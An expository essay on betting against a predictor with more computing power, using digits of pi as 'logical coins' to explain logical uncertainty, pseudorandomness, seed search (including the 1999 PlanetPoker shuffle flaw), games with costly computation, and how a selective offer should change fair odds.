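# Betting and bargaining with a predictor who can compute what you cannot

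## Logical coins, bounded reasoners and predictors

A logical coin is a mathematical fact that people use instead of a tossed coin to decide a bet or a deal. The usual choice is a distant digit of pi. The millionth decimal digit, for example, has always been either odd or even, but hardly anyone could say offhand which. To a person with pencil and paper the digit is as good as random, while someone with a computer can work it out. The subject belongs to decision theory and game theory, and it starts from situations where one party can be certain of a fact and the other has no idea, even though both have made the same observations.

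Suppose a stranger with a powerful computer offers a bet to a passer-by who has no computer. She wins $10 if the millionth digit is odd and pays $10 if it is even. She cannot calculate the digit and knows of no reason to favour odd over even, so she treats it like a coin toss. The stranger may have calculated it before offering the bet. *Should logical probabilities be updateless too?*, a post about a problem of Wei Dai's, uses this digit as the coin in a version of counterfactual mugging, a thought experiment in which a stranger asks for money and explains that he would have paid out had the coin landed the other way.

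### The terms

The bettor's *credence* that the digit is odd is her degree of belief, expressed as a probability between 0 and 1. The *expected value* of a bet is the sum of its possible results, each multiplied by the credence that it will happen. If her credence in odd is p, the bet is worth 10p − 10(1 − p) dollars to her, or 20p − 10. At p = 1/2 the expected value is zero and the bet is at *fair odds*, meaning that neither side expects to gain. Whether odds are fair depends on what one knows. A stranger who has computed the digit has a credence of 1 or 0, so he values the same bet at either plus or minus $10 to her.

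A credence of 1/2 can reflect two different kinds of ignorance. Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2016), in *Logical Induction*, distinguish them using a computer with one input wire and one output wire. An onlooker who knows the program may still be unable to predict the output, either because the input depends on a coin toss she did not see or because she has not had time to reason through what the program does. Their example of the second case is a program that computes the parity of the 87,653rd digit of pi. How the coin landed is an *empirical fact*, which she can learn only by observing the world. The parity of the digit is a *logical fact*, which she can work out by reasoning or calculation alone.

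*Logical uncertainty* is the state of not knowing a logical fact because one has not done the calculation or lacks the resources to do it. *Embedded Agency* (2019) defines it more broadly, as uncertainty about the consequences of one's own beliefs. *New report* (2015), the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI)'s announcement of a paper by Nate Soares and Benja Fallenstein, explains that a logically uncertain reasoner can know a programming language and a program without knowing what the program outputs. Most practical situations mix logical and empirical uncertainty. A poker player does not know which cards her opponent holds, and even if she could see them, she may be too slow to work out her chances.

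Credences about logical facts need not be 1/2, and they can be well or badly founded. In *Logical Uncertainty and Logical Induction*, Yuan (2016) considers a very large number N that might be prime. Before any tests of divisibility, a reasonable credence that N is prime is about 1/ln N, which is the approximate density of primes near N by the prime number theorem. For a number of about a hundred digits, that is roughly 1 in 230. If the bettor then notices that the last digit is odd, she can rule out the even candidates, and her credence should double to about 1 in 115. This change comes only from thinking about a number she already had, without learning anything new about the world.

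Credences about digits of pi are less well founded. Yuan assigns about 1/10 to each possible value of the 10¹⁰⁰th digit, but notes that the digits are not random and that mathematicians have not proved that all ten occur equally often in the long run. *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality* (2023), which treats remote digits of pi as the standard example in this field, says its authors know of no answer to whether one can guess the n-th digit better than at random in time that grows more slowly than n. The bettor's 1/2 therefore rests on the lack of any known shortcut rather than on a proof.

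A *bounded reasoner* is an agent with limited time, memory or computing power. Every actual agent is one. What an agent can compute depends on its method as much as on its machinery. The schoolbook series π/4 = 1 − 1/3 + 1/5 − 1/7 + … fixes every digit of pi, but reaching the millionth digit by adding up its terms would take a number of terms that is itself about a million digits long. John Machin's formula of 1706, π/4 = 4 arctan(1/5) − arctan(1/239), needs only a little over 900,000 terms, each computed to a million decimal places. A computer can do this easily, but it is still impractical by hand.

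The *predictor* is the party with more computing power. Writers of thought experiments often call it Omega and give it almost any ability, but its advantage need not be large. *The Ghost in the Quantum Turing Machine* (2013) argues that an agent, Alice, needs only slightly more computing power than another agent, Bob, to foresee what he will do. It compares this to a result from complexity theory, the study of how much time and memory problems require: a single program that takes n^2.0001 steps can simulate any program that takes n^2 steps. Some puzzles about logical coins need a predictor who can both compute a digit and foresee an agent's choices, but the $10 bet needs only one who can compute the digit.

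### Four bets at even money

A bet on pi is like a bet on a coin, but only in some respects. In each of the four cases below, the bettor's credence is 1/2.

| The bet is on | Does the bettor know the answer? | Does the stranger? | What would settle it for the bettor |
|---|---|---|---|
| a coin not yet tossed | no | no | waiting for the toss, then looking |
| a tossed coin under the stranger's hand | no | yes, he looked | looking, or a report she can trust |
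| a digit of pi that neither has computed | no | no | calculation |
| a digit of pi that only the stranger has computed | no | yes, he calculated | calculation, or a report she can trust |

Before the toss, neither party has an advantage in predicting how the coin will land. Mahadevan and Yong (2011) note in *Probability, physics, and the coin toss* that Newtonian mechanics governs a toss, so somebody who knew the coin's exact speed and spin could in principle calculate the result. The coin's fall and the digit are therefore both fixed, but the digit can be predicted by calculation alone, without the measurements of the thumb and the air that the coin requires.

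Once the coin is under the stranger's hand, he knows how it landed and she does not, because only he has seen it. She could find out by peeking, but not by thinking harder.

The parties are on equal terms again when they bet on a digit that neither has computed. Nobody has the resources to compute Yuan's 10¹⁰⁰th digit, however, so a bet on it could never be settled. A usable logical coin has to be infeasible to compute when the parties agree the bet and feasible to compute when they settle it. Either party could therefore do the calculation early, which is impossible with an untossed coin, and the other might never find out.

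When only the stranger has computed the digit, the gap between his credence and the bettor's is as wide as it was with the covered coin. But the bettor already has all the evidence she needs. She knows what pi is and could even have Machin's formula with her, and together these determine the digit, so she lacks only the calculation. The case resembles the covered coin because the stranger is certain and she is not, but it also resembles the digit nobody has computed because calculation would remove her ignorance. Much of the argument over logical coins is about which resemblance should matter.

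### Logical omniscience

The axioms of probability don't allow for the bettor's kind of ignorance, even though probability theory is the obvious tool for someone who has to bet without knowing the answer. Dogramaci (2018), in *Solving the Problem of Logical Omniscience*, states them in a standard form: every logical truth has probability 1, no proposition has a negative probability, and if two propositions logically exclude each other, the probability that one or the other is true is the sum of their probabilities. It follows that a proposition can never be less probable than something that entails it. If p entails q, then q is true either with p or without it, so the probability of q equals the probability of p plus the probability of "q and not p", which cannot be negative.

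If the millionth digit is odd, that fact follows from the axioms of arithmetic and the definition of pi, so anyone who is certain of those must be certain that the digit is odd. Garrabrant and colleagues make the same argument about a digit that might be a 7: if it is a 7, a perfect Bayesian (a reasoner whose credences always obey the probability axioms) must be at least as sure of that as of 1 + 1 = 2. If the millionth digit is even, the only permissible credence in odd is 0. The bettor's credence of 1/2 therefore breaks the probability axioms in either case. They require her to be certain that the digit is odd or certain that it is even, but they don't help her work out which.

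Philosophers call this requirement *logical omniscience*: a reasoner must already accept every logical consequence of what she believes. Garrabrant and colleagues trace recognition of the problem back at least to the statistician I. J. Good in 1950. It arises because, as Yuan explains, credences about mathematics that obey the probability axioms amount to a distribution over models, meaning structures in which all the axioms of arithmetic hold. The probability of a statement is the share of the weight on models where it is true. A coin lands heads in some possible worlds and tails in others, so the weight can be split between the two outcomes, but a provable statement is true in every model and must therefore have probability 1.

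Assigning a credence of 1/2 to each parity of the digit, while leaving the rest of logic unchanged, leads to nonsense. *Logical Uncertainty*, a wiki entry on the discussion site LessWrong, gives an example. One of the two parities is false, and in classical logic a logical falsehood implies anything, including that the bettor will win a billion dollars. If she gives that parity a credence of 1/2, the bet appears to be worth at least $500 million to her. The argument assumes that she can use every consequence of the false parity. But to derive that she will win the billion dollars, she would first have to refute that parity, which means computing the digit, and her credence would then no longer be 1/2.

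Many Bayesians defend logical omniscience as an ideal that people can only approach. Dogramaci considers two readings of this defence and rejects both. On the first, the ideal ignores the limits of memory and time, as a physicist ignores friction. This makes the theory easier to work with but gives no reason to believe its odder results. On the second, the ideal is a perfectly rational person, who never violates a norm of reason. This defence works only if some norm demands more memory or faster calculation, and Dogramaci thinks none does.

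David Christensen makes the best case against Dogramaci. In his example, Kelly is confident that anyone near a grizzly cub in the wild is in danger and that she is near one, but not that she is in danger. This is plainly a failure of reason, and Christensen argues that someone free of all such failures would be logically omniscient. Dogramaci replies, using an idea of Gilbert Harman's, that people must accept a consequence of their beliefs only if they have, or ought to have, an interest in it, and only if it is simple or they recognise it as a consequence. Kelly's being in danger meets both conditions, but someone who has never had reason to think about Fermat's last theorem need not have a view on it.

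The bet on pi is a harder case for this answer than Fermat's theorem. The bettor has $10 at stake on the digit, and every step of the calculation is simple, but there are far too many steps. She is excused because the calculation takes so much work, which the axioms don't take into account. The larger goal of *Plausibility and probability in deductive reasoning* (2017) is therefore a decision theory that accounts for the computation reasoning requires. Garrabrant and colleagues note that the statistician L. J. Savage called for such an extension in 1967. In the same year, Ian Hacking proposed a more modest repair, on which Dogramaci builds, that requires certainty in a logical truth only from someone who knows that it is one. This permits the bettor's credence of 1/2, but it doesn't settle which credence she should have before she sees a proof, an objection Garrabrant and colleagues raise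 against repairs of this type.

The stranger isn't logically omniscient either. According to *Embedded Agency*, no computable assignment of probabilities can be consistent with a sufficiently rich theory, so no machine could be logically omniscient across the whole of arithmetic. Any one digit of pi, though, takes only a finite calculation. The stranger has computed more than the bettor, but he too will eventually run out of computing power.

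### What the bet leaves open

The $10 bet raises three questions. The first is how the digit can be random for her but not for him. The digit involves no physical chance, so if 1/2 is the right credence for her, the reason must be what somebody with her resources could detect. Computer scientists call output *pseudorandom* if a fixed rule produces it but nobody below a given computing power can tell it from truly random output.

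His head start can change the value of the bet. If he would have made the same offer whatever the digit was, her probability of 1/2 may be good enough. But if he proposes that she take odd only when he has found the digit to be even, he is making a *selective offer*, and her calculation of zero expected value no longer holds.

The stranger with the computer has observed nothing that the bettor has missed, and given enough time she could work out what he knows without asking him. His advantage therefore seems to differ from the usual kind of *private information*, the economist's term for knowledge relevant to a deal that one party has and the other lacks. A man selling a car with a bad gearbox, for example, has driven the car, while the buyer has not.

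## How a fixed mathematical fact can look random to one party only

Calling the millionth digit of pi random for the bettor requires a definition of randomness that a fixed digit can satisfy. *Pseudorandom Generators* (Goldreich, 2008) describes a theory from the study of computational complexity that makes randomness relative to what an observer can compute. The digit isn't random under the two older mathematical theories. Claude Shannon's information theory treats randomness as missing information and measures it by *entropy*, the average number of bits needed to report an outcome. The digit has only one possible value, so its entropy is zero. Ray Solomonoff, Andrei Kolmogorov and Gregory Chaitin treated randomness as a lack of structure, so that a string is random if no program much shorter than the string can print it. Pi's digits aren't random by this definition either, because a short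 program can print as many of them as anyone wants.

Goldreich illustrates the idea with Bob guessing how a coin tossed by Alice will land. If he guesses before the toss, he is right half the time. He does no better while the coin is in the air, because although its motion already determines how it will land, he can't measure that motion accurately. Instruments that record the motion precisely don't help him if he can't work through the readings before the coin lands. He can improve only by connecting the instruments to a computer fast enough to solve the equations of motion, even though the computer adds no new readings. The bettor is like Bob with the instruments but no computer.

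### The next-bit test

A *pseudorandom generator* is a fixed rule that stretches a short random string, the *seed*, into a longer pseudorandom one. To make "pseudorandom" exact, let G be the rule, s a random seed of k bits, and r a string of n coin tosses, where n is larger than k. An observer D receives either G(s) or r and answers 1 or 0. The observer's *advantage* is

|Pr[D(G(s)) = 1] − Pr[D(r) = 1]|,

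the difference that the source of the string makes to the answer. Goldreich's definition covers every observer whose running time grows no faster than some fixed power of k. As k grows, the advantage must eventually fall below 1/k, below 1/k², and below every other fraction of that form. Stanford's *Pseudo-Random Number Generators*, a set of notes on cryptography, also gives a version with fixed numbers, in which no observer who runs for at most t steps may have an advantage of ε or more. This suits a bet better, since the bettor has a particular computer and a particular amount of time.

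Ordinary statistical tests are a much weaker standard. The Stanford notes give the example of a generator that repeatedly replaces a number s with the remainder of as + b after division by a prime p, and outputs the last binary digit. It counts as a good generator by the traditional tests, but anyone who has seen about log₂ p bits of output can efficiently recover the seed and predict every later bit.

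The *next-bit test* is closer to what a bettor cares about. An observer sees the first i bits of the generator's output and guesses the next one. The generator passes the test for a time limit t and a margin ε if no method that runs within t steps guesses correctly with probability 1/2 + ε or more for any i.

Andrew Yao proved in 1982 that a generator that passes this test also passes every other efficient test. The converse is easy to prove, because anyone who can predict the bits can tell them from coin tosses by counting how many predictions are correct. Yao's direction is harder, because a test might detect a pattern spread over the whole string without offering any obvious way to guess a particular bit.

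The proof uses a *hybrid argument*. Suppose a test accepts 64 bits of a generator's output with probability 0.6, but accepts 64 coin tosses with probability 0.5. Consider strings whose first i bits come from the generator and the rest from coin tosses. As i goes from 0 to 64, the probability of acceptance rises from 0.5 to 0.6, so at least one of the 64 steps must raise it by at least 0.1/64, or about 0.0016. That step replaces one coin toss with the generator's bit, and an observer who has seen all the earlier bits can use the test to predict it. She guesses the bit by tossing a coin, fills in the remaining places with more tosses, and runs the test. If the test accepts the string, she keeps her guess; otherwise she reverses it. She will be right with probability at least 1/2 + 0.1/64. So if nobody can predict any bit with even that small an advantage, no test that takes a similar amount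 of computation can distinguish the generator's output from coin tosses with an advantage of 0.1.

Any betting strategy can serve as a test of whether bits are random, with its winnings as the result. If a strategy that the bettor has enough computing power to run did noticeably better or worse against a pseudorandom sequence than against a coin, it would distinguish the two, which contradicts the definition of pseudorandomness. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (Finzi, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) makes the same argument about quicksort, a sorting program that can make random choices. Quicksort must run nearly as fast with pseudorandom bits as with random ones, because otherwise its running time would distinguish them.

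### What is proved and what is assumed

Yao's theorem doesn't show that any pseudorandom generator exists. Goldreich states that such generators exist if and only if *one-way functions* do. A one-way function is easy to compute, but no efficient method can reverse it except on a negligible share of inputs. Nobody has proved that one-way functions exist, so cryptographers build generators on problems they believe to be hard, such as factoring large numbers.

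A construction by Manuel Blum and Silvio Micali uses a public rule to produce bits that one party knows in advance and the other can only guess. It needs a one-way function f that sends each k-bit string to a different k-bit string, and a *hard-core bit* b(x), which is easy to compute from x but which nobody can efficiently guess from f(x) with more than a negligible advantage over chance. The owner of the seed s computes the sequence s, f(s), f(f(s)) and so on, records the hard-core bit of each term, and announces these bits in reverse order. The owner therefore already knows the next bit, while an outsider trying to predict it would in effect have to guess b(x) from f(x).

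Some generators need no unproved assumption. Goldreich notes that rules exist whose output looks random to every observer below exponential size, provided the rules themselves may take an enormous time to run, so nobody could use one to settle a bet. There are also proven constructions for observers with other limits, such as too little memory. No one has proved that a rule can run quickly and still look random to observers who spend far more time than the rule takes. A logical coin doesn't need a gap that large, because the stranger is allowed to do more computation than the bettor. According to Finzi and colleagues, cryptographers have also built schemes around smaller gaps in computing power, including one by Ralph Merkle in 1978 for observers limited to quadratic time, and believe that they are secure.

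The digits of pi are only conjectured to look random to anyone without the computing power to calculate them. They have no seed and are not generated by a one-way function. But the work needed to compute them is known. With Machin's formula, the number of terms and the length of each term both grow in proportion to n, so the work of reaching the n-th digit grows roughly as n². By this method, the millionth digit takes on the order of a trillion single-digit steps, though faster methods exist.

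These definitions are also hard to apply to the $10 bet, because they concern long strings and random seeds, while the bet concerns the parity of one digit. A program that only prints "odd" and one that only prints "even" both take almost no time to run, and one of them is certainly right about the millionth digit, so no single digit can be unpredictable in the technical sense. But the bettor can't tell which program to trust. The best defence of her probability of 1/2 is that any method she has time to run would probably be right about half the time over many remote digits, for instance at positions chosen at random. That average is less of a guide if the stranger chose this digit after computing it, which would make the bet a selective offer.

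### Searching for the seed

A small example gives exact numbers. Take a public rule with a 32-bit seed, and suppose that both parties have watched it produce 64 bits and are about to bet on the 65th. There are 2³², or about 4.3 billion, possible seeds. If the rule is any good, a wrong seed will reproduce all 64 bits with a probability of about 1/2⁶⁴, so the expected number of wrong seeds that fit is about 2³²/2⁶⁴, or one in 4.3 billion. The bits already seen almost surely fix the seed, and with it the next bit. (After only 32 bits, by contrast, about one wrong seed would fit.)

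The predictor can try all 2³² seeds. He runs the rule on each, keeps the one that matches, and reads off the 65th bit.

The bettor can try only 2²⁰ seeds, about a million. If no method is faster than trying seeds one by one, she finds the right one with probability 2²⁰/2³² = 1/4096, and otherwise has to guess. Her chance of being right is therefore 1/4096 + (4095/4096) × 1/2 = 1/2 + 1/8192, or about 50.01 per cent. If she could choose her side of an even $10 bet, this edge would be worth about a quarter of a cent. To be right 51 per cent of the time, she would have to search 2 per cent of the seeds, about 86 million. So he can be certain of the 65th bit while she can barely do better than chance, although they have seen the same data and know the same rule.

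Finzi and colleagues turn this dependence on the observer into a measure of information. For a given time limit, they look for the program that minimizes the sum of its own length and the average number of extra bits needed to encode the data with its help. The program's length is the *epiplexity*, which measures the structure an observer with that limit can learn. The extra bits are the *time-bounded entropy*, which measures what remains unpredictable. They prove that if a pseudorandom generator stretches k bits to n, its output has a time-bounded entropy of nearly n for every polynomial-time observer, and almost no epiplexity. Its Shannon entropy is only k, because the seed determines the whole output. With a 256-bit seed, a million bits of output would contain roughly a million bits of randomness for somebody who can't find the seed, but only 256 by Shannon's measure.

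The measure was developed to compare training data for machine-learning systems, but it also bears on what the bettor gains by calculating. By Shannon's and Kolmogorov's measures, a deterministic calculation can't meaningfully add information. Finzi and colleagues count this as a paradox, since mathematicians learn things by reasoning from axioms. If information depends on computing power, it is no longer surprising that the bettor learns something by working out the digit.

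### A poker site's shuffle

In 1999 a group at Reliable Software Technologies carried out a seed search against PlanetPoker, a working online card room (Arkin, Hill and colleagues, 1999). The group had noticed that ASF, the company behind the software, had published its shuffling procedure to persuade players that the game was fair. A deck of 52 cards has 52! possible orders, about 2²²⁶. The program's random number generator took a 32-bit seed, so it could produce only about 4 billion of these orders. The program set the seed from the number of milliseconds since midnight, which left only 86,400,000 possibilities. The group reduced these to around 200,000 by synchronising their own program with the server's clock.

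The game was Texas Hold'em, in which each player holds two cards and the dealer then turns three face up for everyone. The program generated shuffles until it found the one with those five cards in the right places, then displayed every other player's hand and the cards still to come. It did this after the first of four rounds of betting. Once it had found one correct seed, it could match the server's clock to within a few seconds and identify each later shuffle in less than a second.

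Arkin and colleagues reported that a 400-megahertz Pentium could check about 2 million seeds a minute. There are 52 × 51 × 50 × 49 × 48, or about 312 million, ways to deal five cards to known positions. These two figures give a rough idea of how much each reduction in the number of possible seeds helped.

| Seeds to search | Number | Time at 2 million a minute | Wrong seeds expected to fit five cards |
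|---|---|---|---|
| all 32-bit seeds | about 4.3 billion | 36 hours | about 14 |
| every millisecond of the day | 86.4 million | 43 minutes | about 0.3 |
| after matching the clock | about 200,000 | 6 seconds | less than 0.001 |

Without the clock, the search would have been too slow to help during a hand, and five cards would not always have been enough to identify the shuffle. The clock reading is an empirical fact, so the cheat's advantage would have come partly from observation and partly from calculation. But any player at the table could have read the published procedure and estimated the server's time. The other players lacked a program that combined this information with their cards.

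The investigators also found a statistical flaw in the shuffle. It swapped each card with one from anywhere in the deck, which made some orders more likely than others. With three cards, 27 equally likely sequences of swaps lead to only 6 orders, and 27 is not divisible by 6. A patient player could have profited from the bias, but fixing it would not have made the seed harder to find. Arkin and colleagues recommended a 64-bit seed from a hardware source of randomness. Searching all 2⁶⁴ seeds at their Pentium's speed would take over 17 million years. ASF changed its procedure after they reported the problem.

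### Matching pennies against a stronger player

Unlike the card room, which didn't know that anyone was searching for its seeds, both players in *matching pennies* know that they are trying to outguess each other. Each player secretly chooses heads or tails, and they reveal their choices together. The predictor wins $1 if the choices match, and the other player wins $1 if they differ. If the other player chooses by tossing a fair coin every time, the predictor wins half the rounds in the long run, however clever he is.

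If she uses the rule with the 32-bit seed instead of tossing a coin, a predictor who can't search the seeds still wins about half the time. One who can search them all breaks even on average for the first few dozen rounds, while he collects her choices. After 64 rounds he almost certainly has the seed, and he wins every round from then on. Over 1,000 rounds he can expect to gain at least $936. *How to Gamble Against All Odds* (Bavly and Peretz, 2013) gives the general condition for replacing random moves with pseudorandom ones, which is that the pattern must be too complicated for any actual opponent to recognise.

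A fair coin would protect her completely, so she needs a reason not to use one. In *Algorithmic Rationality*, Halpern and Pass (2014) study games in which randomising, like any other computation, can have a cost. In their version of rock-paper-scissors, a fixed choice costs 1 and a randomised choice costs 2, and each player's result is the payoff minus the cost. This game has no *Nash equilibrium*, meaning a pair of strategies from which neither player would gain by switching alone. If a player randomises, some fixed choice does at least as well against the opponent and costs less, so the player gains by switching to it. But if both players make fixed choices, at least one of them can do better by changing. The same reasoning applies to matching pennies.

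Halpern and Pass have a second version in which the first 10,000 steps of computation are free. It still has no equilibrium, because a player with a fair coin and limited time can't give three options a probability of exactly 1/3. This problem doesn't carry over to matching pennies, which needs only a probability of 1/2, and a single toss supplies that. Halpern and Pass also show that an equilibrium exists under certain natural conditions, such as when randomising is free. A weak player is therefore safe if she has a coin, and in danger only if she has to imitate one.

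People are poor at producing random sequences, and Halpern and Pass suggest that this explains the imperfect mixing seen in tennis serves and football penalties. A sequence is good enough if it looks random to an opponent using as much computation as they are willing to put into predicting it. Even an opponent with a powerful computer is harmless if the prize is smaller than the cost of running the search.

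They show how the cost of thinking can change the right choice with a game for one player. She receives a random odd number and may declare it prime or composite, for $2 if she is right and a loss of $1,000 if she is wrong, or she may decline to answer and take $1. Standard game theory, which treats computation as free, tells her to work out the answer however long the number is. Once the calculation costs more than the extra dollar, declining is better. Guessing is no substitute. About 1 in 35 odd numbers of a hundred binary digits is prime, so a flat answer of "composite" would lose her about $27 on average. (Primes thin out, however, and for numbers of more than about 2,900 binary digits the flat answer is worth more than $1.)

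### The race for computing power

Hibbard's *Adversarial Sequence Prediction* studies a game like matching pennies in which both players are programs that learn. In each round an *evader* chooses 0 or 1 based on the predictor's past guesses, and the predictor guesses that choice based on the evader's past choices. Hibbard proves that for any computable limit on running time, there is a predictor that, against any evader within that limit, eventually guesses correctly in every round. In round n, this predictor runs all evader programs up to length n, discards those that disagree with the evader's choices so far, and copies the next choice of the first program left. A wrong program early in the list can cause an error, but it is then discarded. The evader's actual program is on the list from some round on, so the errors eventually stop.

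The same proof works for evaders. Reversing every output of this predictor gives an evader that eventually escapes every predictor within the limit. So the side with enough computing power to simulate all possible opponents wins. A player who makes truly random choices still wins half the rounds, but one who makes pseudorandom choices loses to a sufficiently powerful opponent.

By round 100, the predictor in the proof has to consider about 10³⁰ programs, so Hibbard ran software experiments with simpler players. Each player used a lookup table to learn the other's behaviour, and the size of the table represented its computing power. Both players usually began with tables of the same size, and each table grew or shrank as its owner won or lost. Over a broad range of settings, one player ended up with all the computing power and kept it. More frequent random moves made the game stable, and neither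 player could keep all the computing power.

Hibbard takes this as evidence that the race is also unstable at realistic levels of computing power. But in the experiments, the winner of each round got a larger table, so an early lead would tend to grow. The experiments show what happens when successful prediction leads to more computing power. That is plausible in the financial markets Hibbard has in mind, but it need not be true of a single bet. He gives no figures for how quickly one side took over.

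Scott Garrabrant, the first author of *Logical Induction*, has an argument that it is impossible in general for a predictor to dominate every rival, even within its own class of running times. A predictor *dominates* a rival if its probability of guessing the first n bits of a sequence correctly never falls below some fixed fraction of the rival's, however large n becomes. Let g(n) be the number of times that 2 divides n, so g(8) = 3 and g(12) = 2. The argument uses a sequence whose n-th bit takes g(n) × 2ⁿ steps to compute and looks like a coin toss to anyone who uses fewer steps.

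A predictor that spends 2 × 2ⁿ steps on the n-th bit can compute the bits for which g(n) is at most 2, and has to guess the rest. A rival that spends 3 × 2ⁿ steps can also compute the bits for which g(n) is 3, which are the 8th, the 24th, the 40th and every sixteenth bit after that. There are 100 of these among the first 1,600 bits, and the predictor has only an even chance of guessing each one. The rival's probability of getting all 1,600 right is therefore 2¹⁰⁰ times as high, and the ratio keeps growing as the sequence continues. The two still belong to the same class, because complexity theorists ignore constant factors such as 2 and 3 when they classify running times. The same argument works for any constant, so every predictor in the class has a rival in that class that it fails to dominate.

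On a sequence like Garrabrant's, someone with only 50% more time than the stranger can be certain of bits that the stranger still has to treat as coin tosses. Extra time doesn't help on every sequence, such as a string of zeros or digits that both can compute. The argument also doesn't rule out a predictor that dominates everyone in a class of much faster ones, where the gap in time is more than a constant factor.

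## Fair odds when the other side can compute the answer

A bettor may be right to have a credence of 1/2 that the millionth digit of pi is odd, but wrong to use that credence when a stranger with a powerful computer offers to bet with her about it. The offer is additional information, so she needs her credence that the digit is odd *given that this stranger has offered her this bet*.

### The offer as evidence

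Let p be her credence, before anyone offers her anything, that she would win the bet. Let a be the chance that the stranger makes the offer if she would win, and b the chance that he makes it if she would lose. She can end up with an offer in two ways. Either she would win and he makes the offer, which has probability pa, or she would lose and he makes it, which has probability (1 − p)b. Her probability of winning, now that she has the offer, is the winning share of the total:

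q = pa / (pa + (1 − p)b).

This is Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in light of evidence, which here is the offer itself. Suppose p is 0.5, a is 0.2 and b is 0.8. Of 100 remote digits, 50 are odd, and the stranger offers her a bet on odd for 10 of the odd digits and 40 of the even ones. She would win 10 of these 50 bets, so q is 0.2. If she stakes $10 at even money, she loses $6 per bet on average. The fair odds are 4 to 1, so he should put up $40 against her $10.

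The stranger's habits multiply the fair odds by b/a, whatever the starting odds. If she bets that the digit is a 7, with a credence of 1/10, the fair odds without selection are 9 to 1. If a is 0.2 and b is 0.8, they become 36 to 1.

| How the stranger behaves, for p = 1/2 | a | b | q | Fair odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| always makes the offer | 1 | 1 | 1/2 | 1 to 1 |
| makes it rarely, whatever the digit | 0.2 | 0.2 | 1/2 | 1 to 1 |
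| holds back half the time if she would win | 0.5 | 1 | 1/3 | 2 to 1 |
| mostly makes it when she would lose | 0.2 | 0.8 | 1/5 | 4 to 1 |
| makes it only when she would lose | 0 | 0.8 | 0 | none |

Whenever a equals b, the two cancel and q equals p. It makes no difference to her whether the stranger has computed the digit, as long as he would have made the same offer anyway. When a is 0, she is certain to lose, and no odds would make the bet worth taking. The harm comes from the stranger using the answer to decide whether to offer the bet, and his knowledge matters because he needs at least some idea of the answer to do that.

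Asking for better odds may not protect her, because a and b describe his behaviour at particular odds. If she replies to his even-money offer by demanding 4 to 1, he has even less reason to go ahead when he knows that she would win, so a falls. A stranger who knows the digit and cares only about money will refuse any odds when she would win. The 4 to 1 in the example is fair only if his habits stay the same when the odds change.

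She also has to estimate a and b, which usually means guessing at his motives. Suppose she thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that he makes the offer only when she would lose, and that otherwise he always makes it. Then a is 0.9, b is 1, and q is 9/19, or about 47 per cent. Even with this mild suspicion, she now expects to lose 53 cents on average on the even-money bet.

If the coin is logical and the digit is in fact even, a in the formula is the chance that he would make the offer in a mathematically impossible situation. She can still make sense of a the way she made sense of her credence of 1/2, by thinking of many remote digits that look alike to her and asking how often he would make the offer on the odd ones.

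### Choosing the side or the digit

A stranger who offers everybody a bet can still be selective, because he can calculate the answer before choosing the terms. Suppose he always proposes a bet on the millionth digit but gives her the losing side 80 per cent of the time. If he has given her odd, then a, the chance that he does so when the digit is odd, is 0.2, and b, the chance that he does so when the digit is even, is 0.8. Her chance of winning is 1/5, the same as when he sometimes stayed silent.

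Choosing the digit is even more effective. Suppose he computes several digits, offers her a bet on odd for one that is even, and picks at random only if all of them are odd. With two digits to choose from, she wins only if both are odd, so q is 1/4 and the fair odds are 3 to 1. With ten digits, she wins one time in 1,024. Before he speaks, it is reasonable for her to have a credence of 1/2 that each digit is odd, and learning more about how often odd digits occur in pi wouldn't help her.

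The millionth digit is an obvious choice. A bet on the 1,048,613th should worry her more, because he may have searched for a digit that favors him. But even with the millionth digit, he can choose whether to count from the decimal point or from the initial 3, and which parity wins.

Her starting credence also depends on what sort of number he is likely to use. In *the many counterfactuals of counterfactual mugging*, a LessWrong discussion, one contributor proposes treating Omega's choice of number as uncertain. If Omega bets on the first digit of a huge tower of exponents, that digit follows Benford's law, which gives digit d a probability of log₁₀(1 + 1/d). About 30 per cent of such numbers begin with 1, and about 61 per cent begin with an odd digit. If the bettor can't tell whether Omega used such a number or a remote digit of pi, and thinks the two equally likely, her credence in odd should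 be about 55 per cent.

### Can one trust Omega to choose fairly?

Participants in an online discussion of counterfactual mugging disagreed about this freedom of choice. One commenter asked how Omega arrives at a logical coin, since somebody has to pick n and decide whether the player pays on odd or even. The commenter was prepared to assume that Omega never lies, but not that he chooses fairly, since Omega could search for a suitable digit and then describe the digit and the deal honestly. The commenter would have accepted the coin if Omega had rolled a die to pick from a list of statements of which half are true, or if Omega had settled on the bet before computing the digit, while Omega's own credence was still 1/2.

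The answer was that the thought experiment assumes an Omega who plays unconditionally. Whether the coin is fair then depends on the player's initial uncertainty about mathematics, and she needn't wonder which of many possible Omegas she has met. The person who gave this answer admitted that it was a big assumption. The inventor of a thought experiment is free to declare that a equals b, but someone offered a bet in real life can't rely on that.

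Another commenter objected that a physical toss *screens off* Omega's influence on the result, while a logical coin does not. That is, once you know the physical coin was fairly tossed, facts about Omega give no further clue to how it landed. Someone replied by suggesting a world in which the millionth digit is simply written into Omega's program. But that raises the question of who wrote the program, and if a second Omega did, the same problem arises.

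The objection is right that Omega can pick a digit he knows is even but can't pick a fair coin he knows will land tails. But it overstates how much a toss protects the player. If Omega tosses a coin, looks at it, and approaches people only after tails, anyone who accepts his bet on heads will lose, even though the coin is fair. He could also toss ten coins and mention only one that landed tails. A toss protects the player if Omega commits to the bet beforehand, when nobody knows the result. There is no such time for a digit of pi, because Omega could have computed it at any point.

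Two possible remedies came up in that discussion. Omega could toss a coin to decide whether odd or even will be the losing parity. In a world with no randomness, cryptography might give agents with limited computing power an equivalent guarantee.

### What the other side's willingness to bet implies

Economists have studied the same inference for cases in which the better-informed party has observed something. Two people have *common knowledge* of a fact if both know it, each knows that the other knows it, each knows that the other knows that, and so on without end. Aumann (1976), in *Agreeing to Disagree*, proved that if two people have the same prior probabilities, and their present probabilities for an event are common knowledge, then their present probabilities are equal, even if they have seen different things. *Generalising Aumann's Agreement Theorem* (2022) restates this for a group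 whose members agreed in the past. The bettor and the stranger agreed in this way before the stranger did his calculation, when both would have put the chance of odd at 1/2.

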